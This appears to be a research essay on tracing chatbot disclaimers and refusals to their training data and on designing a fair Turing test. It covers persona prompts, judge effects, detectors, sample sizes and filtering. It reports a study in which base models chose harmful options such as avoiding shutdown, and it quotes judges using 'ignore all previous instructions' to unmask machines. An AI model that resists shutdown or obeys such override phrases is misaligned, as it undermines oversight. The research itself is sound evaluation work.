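### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could trace the source of a disclaimer by labelling it, as Wang and colleagues did with "chicken". Before training a base model, they would replace "As an AI language model" with "Speaking as a heron" in all web pages and with "Speaking as a kettle" in the instruction data. If the model then wrote "Speaking as a heron", it would have learned the disclaimer from the web, and if it wrote "Speaking as a kettle", it would have learned it from the instruction data. A plain "sorry, I don't know how to do that" would contain neither label and could have come from human writing.

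Refusals and lists have no single phrase to replace, so the researchers would need to leave out whole sources of training data. They could train four copies of a model with the same settings and the same amount of text. The first would train only on human writing published before ChatGPT. The other three would add recent web pages, instruction data, and both, respectively. Suppose the four models refused 15%, 20%, 45% and 50% of harmful requests. Human writing would account for 15 percentage points, recent web pages for another 5 and instruction data for another 30. If the last model refused 80% instead, the two added sources would be increasing each other's effect on refusals.

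Each model should get every request three times: once with the names Ruth and Owen, once with the labels "User" and "Assistant", and once with an introduction describing an AI assistant. If human writing is enough to produce refusals, changing the prompt in these ways should change the refusal rate even in the model trained without chatbot text, as the introduction did for Pythia.

The closest existing models come from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on web text, either unfiltered or with most pages about AI removed. They asked each base model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of invented situations, such as one where it could avoid being shut down. The model trained on unfiltered text chose the harmful option 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on filtered text. Adding invented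 documents about well-behaved AIs, which made up about 1% of the training text, lowered the rate to 9%.

How a base model portrays an AI assistant depends partly on what people and models have written about AI, including news and science fiction. This further complicates the three explanations, because such text is neither a leaked chatbot transcript nor instruction data. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so anyone could give the same harmful requests to the models trained on filtered and unfiltered data and compare their refusals. That wouldn't fully separate the explanations, because the filter looks for mentions of AI and would miss chatbot-written text on other subjects, such as a page about bread.

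The full experiment would be expensive but feasible. Tice and colleagues report that each of their runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, for 550 billion tokens. At the same rate, midtraining on 10 billion tokens, as Wang and colleagues did, would take under 400 hours. This shorter version could test developers' data well, but it would be a poor test of leaked text because it would concentrate the chatbot pages at the end of training, where they might affect the model much more than when scattered across years of web pages.

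## What a fair test of conversational indistinguishability would need

A low pass rate can mean that a model is bad at imitating people, that post-training has given it a manner judges recognise, or that nobody gave it a good prompt. GPT-4.5 passed 36% of the time without a persona and 73% with one, so the lower rate doesn't measure how well it can imitate people. Judges also picked GPT-4o as the human slightly less often than they picked ELIZA, which can't mean that GPT-4o is worse at conversation.

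Jones and Bergen argue that a pass with a persona prompt still counts, because people wrote ELIZA's rules too, and developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. With no prompt at all, an assistant would fail by admitting that it is an AI. This is a good defence of 73% as a measure of what GPT-4.5 can do. But the 36% without a persona then mostly measures how the model behaves when it has to guess what would seem human.

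Researchers can separate the effects of prompting and post-training by changing one thing at a time. Testing one model with two different prompts shows the effect of prompting. To see the effect of post-training, they can compare a base model with its instruct version, using the best prompt found for each. A model's best score is a lower bound on its ability to imitate humans, since a better prompt may exist.

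### Whether 73% is a pass

Kang and colleagues object that judges who picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time had noticed a difference but misidentified which was the human. Anyone who reversed their verdicts would have been right in 73% of games. If the games were independent, taking the majority verdict over eleven games and reversing it would give the right answer 95% of the time.

Judges can systematically mistake human text for AI text and AI text for human. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 compare people's answers with its own. It scored 0.79 when asked to find the AI's answer, on a sensitivity scale where zero is guessing, but −1.11, far worse than guessing, when asked to find the human's. In the second task it took longer answers to be human, although GPT-4's were usually longer.

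The main reply is that Turing asked only whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" with a machine in the man's place, and a machine that fools judges more often than that easily meets the standard. Turing considered that a machine's best strategy might be something other than imitating a person, but he thought this unlikely to matter much and assumed that the machine would try to answer as a person naturally would. A machine that wins by repeating one ideal reply meets the standard but breaks that assumption.

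Jones and Bergen add that people also differ in how human they seem. If two people competed as witnesses, the one closer to the judge's idea of a person might usually win. A machine could therefore seem more human than most people, just as it could write better poetry than most. They also suggest that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if told, as it was, to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

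This reply works for a claim about one individual but not for a claim about people in general. A person could win 73% of games, so the figure doesn't put GPT-4.5 outside the human range. But people drawn at random from one population must average 50% against each other. So although GPT-4.5 fooled the judges, its conversations were not distributed like those of the people it played against.

Researchers could test Kang and colleagues' objection by telling judges after each game whether they were right, which Jones and Bergen suggest for other reasons. If judges can see a difference between GPT-4.5 and humans, they should learn to reverse their choices, and the rate at which they judge GPT-4.5 to be human should fall from 73% to well below 50%.

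### Scoring conversations in sets

A judge who reads one conversation can't see repetition across conversations. In the "how are you" example, where 48% of people answer "good thanks, you?", a judge who sees single replies prefers that common answer. A second judge, who gets ten replies from the machine and ten from different people and knows how varied people's replies are, can see whether the machine repeats itself.

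| How the machine answers | Pass rate in single games | Judge with ten replies from each side is right |
|---|---|---|
| As varied as people | 50% | 50% |
| Always "good thanks, you?" | 76% | 99.97% |
| "Good thanks, you?" in two-thirds of games, nonsense in the rest | 51% | Over 99.99% |

The usual way of scoring handles the last machine worst. The machine always loses when it produces nonsense and usually wins when it gives its stock reply, so its win rate averages out near 50% and it appears to pass. A base model that was charming in most games and incoherent in the others could get the same score. A win rate near 50% is therefore necessary for indistinguishability but doesn't prove it.

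A similar cancelling happened in a Finnish test of ChatGPT 5.2. In Segersven and Henttonen's *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges gave a verdict after every question, and 66 verdicts were right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided. But judges who relied on language, especially colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right, while the reverse was true of those who looked for known weaknesses of language models.

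The human conversations used for comparison have to match who the machine is supposed to be. If it plays Owen every time, the fair comparison is ten chats with one person, who would have the same job in all of them. A base model with a short prompt might fail this test because it would produce a different Owen in each chat. If each chat is supposed to be with someone new, the fair comparison is ten chats with ten different people, and GPT-4.5 with a single persona might fail because it would play the same introvert every time.

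Training a model to seem human can also make it less varied. When Hasan and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-14B for human-like conversation, its ratings on several traits, including brevity, varied less between dialogues than before. Kang and colleagues' argument about the ideal reply predicts this.

Software can check hundreds of chats, more than most judges would read. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automatic detectors 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. GPTZero picked the human conversation 89% of the time, compared with 55% for the original judges. When the machine had a persona prompt, the judges were right only 40% of the time, while GPTZero did about as well as before, because the persona hid what the judges were looking for but left other evidence in the text.

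GPTZero was right only 59% of the time when the machine was ELIZA, so it mainly detects the wording of modern language models. It also misses most text by base models. A fair test would therefore train a separate classifier on each witness's conversations, as Pagan and colleagues did with social media replies, and test it on conversations it hadn't seen. The results should give both the pass rate and the classifier's accuracy.

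### When an assistant chooses the base model's replies

In the tandem method, the instruction-tuned model must return one of the base model's candidates exactly as written. It can't fix a typo or shorten a sentence, because its own style would then get into the reply.

Kang and colleagues tried two versions of the selector. One first plans what the speaker believes, wants and intends, then scores the candidates. The other checks the candidates in order and takes the first that meets every point on a checklist. On MultiWOZ, the collection of booking dialogues, the tandem came closest to people in how often it greeted, asked, informed and so on. Its distance from the human frequencies for single turns was 0.09, compared with about 0.18 for the larger base models and 0.12 for the best of the larger assistants.

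The base model wrote every word, but the selector changes how often each reply appears. If the base model gives a reply with probability p, the chance that it is among N candidates is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With eight candidates, a reply that the base model would give 5% of the time is among them 34% of the time, so a selector that always picked it when available would make it nearly seven times as common. "Good thanks, you?", which the base model gives 48% of the time, would be among them 99.5% of the time. A selector that always picked that reply would make it the answer nearly every time, even if the base model's own replies were perfectly varied.

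The checklist version can distort the base model's replies much less. Suppose 3% of them are obviously broken and the checklist rejects only those. The other replies each become about 3% more common (1/0.97), and their relative frequencies stay the same. The result comes close to showing how the base model would do without the broken replies.

A tandem's output shouldn't count as a base model's, even though the base model writes the words. Choosing freely among eight candidates is equivalent to making three yes-or-no decisions per turn, or 60 in a chat of 20 turns, so the assistant could be responsible for much of what makes Owen convincing. A test should report the tandem separately and use the checklist version.

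### Who would take part

The experiment below uses the three-party form.

| Machine witness | Suggested model | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean base model | LLaMA 1, 65 billion parameters | Its training text is older than ChatGPT |
| Later base model | Llama-3.1-405B, base | It is much stronger, but may have learned from chatbot text |
| Assistant with a persona | Llama-3.1-405B, instruction-tuned | Comparison with its base version shows the effect of post-training |
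| Assistant without a persona | The same model | Comparison with the row above shows the effect of the prompt |
| Tandem | The base version writes and the instruction-tuned version selects | Comparison with the base version shows the cost of stray replies |
| ELIZA | – | Judges who can't spot it aren't paying attention |

A gap between the two base models would be hard to interpret, because they differ in size and age as well as in exposure to chatbots. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 is closer to LLaMA 1 in size, but the larger version has a known pass rate when given a persona. LLaMA 1's 2,048-token context should be long enough. The median conversation in Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games had 22 messages, which at their limit of 300 characters per message is at most 6,600 characters, or roughly 1,650 tokens. All these models can be downloaded, which matters because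 OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 before the fifteen-minute experiment.

Half of the human witnesses should talk as themselves, and half should play the same character as the machines, to show whether people also do better with a persona. Wellyanto and colleagues used human impersonators in a harder game, where the machine had to pass as one particular person. Judges preferred the machine to that person's friends in 7 of 10 rounds, but ten rounds are too few to distinguish this result from chance. A few witnesses should also play several dozen games each, to show whether any real person wins 73% of the time.

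### Equal effort on prompts

Jones and Bergen chose their persona prompt after trying five prompts on seven models. If a base model were prompted with only the first transcript someone wrote for it, a loss to the assistant would show little about the effect of post-training.

To keep researchers' prompting skill from affecting the result, Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT the game description that human participants received, had it write its own prompt, and used that prompt in every game. A base model can't do this, because it would continue the description instead of writing a prompt. For base models, researchers could set limits, such as five prompts per model and twenty pilot games per prompt, and use the best prompt in the main experiment. The persona prompt and the transcript should contain the same facts about Owen.

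In the Finnish test, the program told ChatGPT to write roughly as many words as the human witness had. Other tests shouldn't copy this, because it hid differences in length, and brevity was the most useful cue in Hasan and colleagues' analysis. A machine witness in an ordinary chat also wouldn't know how much the other witness was writing.

### Judges and length

The choice of judges can change the verdict. With the same persona prompt, Llama-3.1-405B passed in 56% of five-minute games overall, but the rate was 45% with students and 65% with people recruited online.

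Half of the judges should be casual and half expert. Knowing about language models or using chatbots often isn't enough to make someone an expert, since neither consistently predicted accuracy in Jones and Bergen's experiments. The most accurate judges there typed something strange or tried lines such as "ignore all previous instructions". A base model playing Owen has no instructions to ignore, so experts would need other methods for it. They should practise on labelled conversations, including some with base models, and find out after each one whether they were right.

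The wording of the question matters too. When Zhao and colleagues asked judges to pick out GPT-5's answer, the judges' sensitivity was 0.77, but it was only 0.27 when they were asked to pick out the human answer. A fair test should therefore ask half of the judges to identify the person and the other half to identify the machine.

Games should last five or fifteen minutes, and researchers should also count the words. The Finnish games took 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions each, so they probably read less text than the judges in Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games.

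### How many games

Suppose judges really do take a machine for the human 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of games needed is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The numerator is about 1.392, so n is 13.92², or 194 games after rounding up. Detecting a smaller difference takes far more games.

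| True pass rate | Games needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 73% | 35 |

Jones and Bergen had 254 five-minute games for GPT-4.5 with a persona, more than enough to distinguish a rate of 73% from 50%. Their 151 fifteen-minute games for Llama gave them only about a 69% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 60% from 50%. The 95% confidence interval around Llama's 56% runs from about 48% to 64%.

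Segersven and Henttonen declared a pass after 36 games because their judges' accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance. ChatGPT may well have passed, but 36 games are too few to show it. If judges were really right 60% of the time, a test this size would detect the difference from chance only about one time in five. If undecided verdicts count as half right, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 68%.

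Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that any difference is small. To show that a pass rate lies between 40% and 60%, researchers can use an equivalence test to rule out rates outside that range. If the true rate is exactly 50%, 215 games give an 80% chance of showing this. Narrowing the range to 45–55% raises the number of games to 857.

Comparing two machines' pass rates takes more games than comparing one machine's pass rate with 50%, because both rates are uncertain. Distinguishing a base model that passes 50% of the time from an assistant that passes 60% of the time takes 388 games for each.

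The proposed experiment has six machines, two game lengths and two kinds of judge, so 194 games for each of the 24 combinations would make 4,656 games. Combining casual and expert judges gives 388 games for each machine at each length, just enough to compare two machines. Jones and Bergen got about 3.6 usable games per participant in their short experiments and 1.9 in the long one. At those rates, the main experiment would need about 1,850 people, not counting pilot games. Each judge should meet a given machine only once, since several games by the same judge give less information than the same number by different judges.

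A smaller version of the test could use only casual judges and five-minute games. Six machines at 388 games each would require 2,328 games and about 650 people. This would be enough to test the main question, whether a well-prompted base model passes more often than the well-prompted assistant trained from it. It would not show whether either could pass in longer games or with experienced judges.

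### Keeping transcripts out of later training

Once researchers publish transcripts, later models can train on them. Jones and Bergen released theirs, and Hasan and colleagues used them to build the reward that made other models seem more human, then released those models. Hager and colleagues warn that people could use their benchmark to make models harder to detect, and they withheld a detailed analysis of the judges' mistakes.

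A base model trained on these transcripts would have seen real judges' questions and real people's answers, and might do well in a test by recalling them. LLaMA 1 was trained too early to have seen the transcripts, but any newer model might have.

Keeping transcripts secret would prevent this, but it would also prevent useful checks. Hager and colleagues could not have shown how much the judges missed if the conversations had been secret. A reasonable compromise is to publish the scores and share the transcripts with researchers who agree not to train on them or post them online.

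### Showing people unfiltered replies

A base model hasn't been trained to avoid abusive replies, and participants would read its replies live. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that base models can produce harmful text. They mostly send the models' output to other software or to researchers, and suggest that the selector in a tandem could filter out harmful text when other people will see the output.

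A live test needs a filter, but the filter can affect the result. If it blocks 1% of a base model's messages, it has an 18% chance of blocking at least one in a chat where the witness sends 20. A notice to the judge each time might reveal that the witness is a machine. The program should have the model write another reply without telling the judge, and keep the delay before each message the same.

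People are sometimes abusive, so filtering only the machine's messages would make it politer than the human witnesses. The same filter should apply to human witnesses, who would have to rewrite any blocked message. Participants should be adults who know that either witness might say something offensive. If the warning mentioned only the machine, a judge might take any rude reply from a human witness as proof that the witness was a machine. The results should include the share of each witness's messages that were blocked, because a base model that passes only after heavy filtering has not passed on its own.
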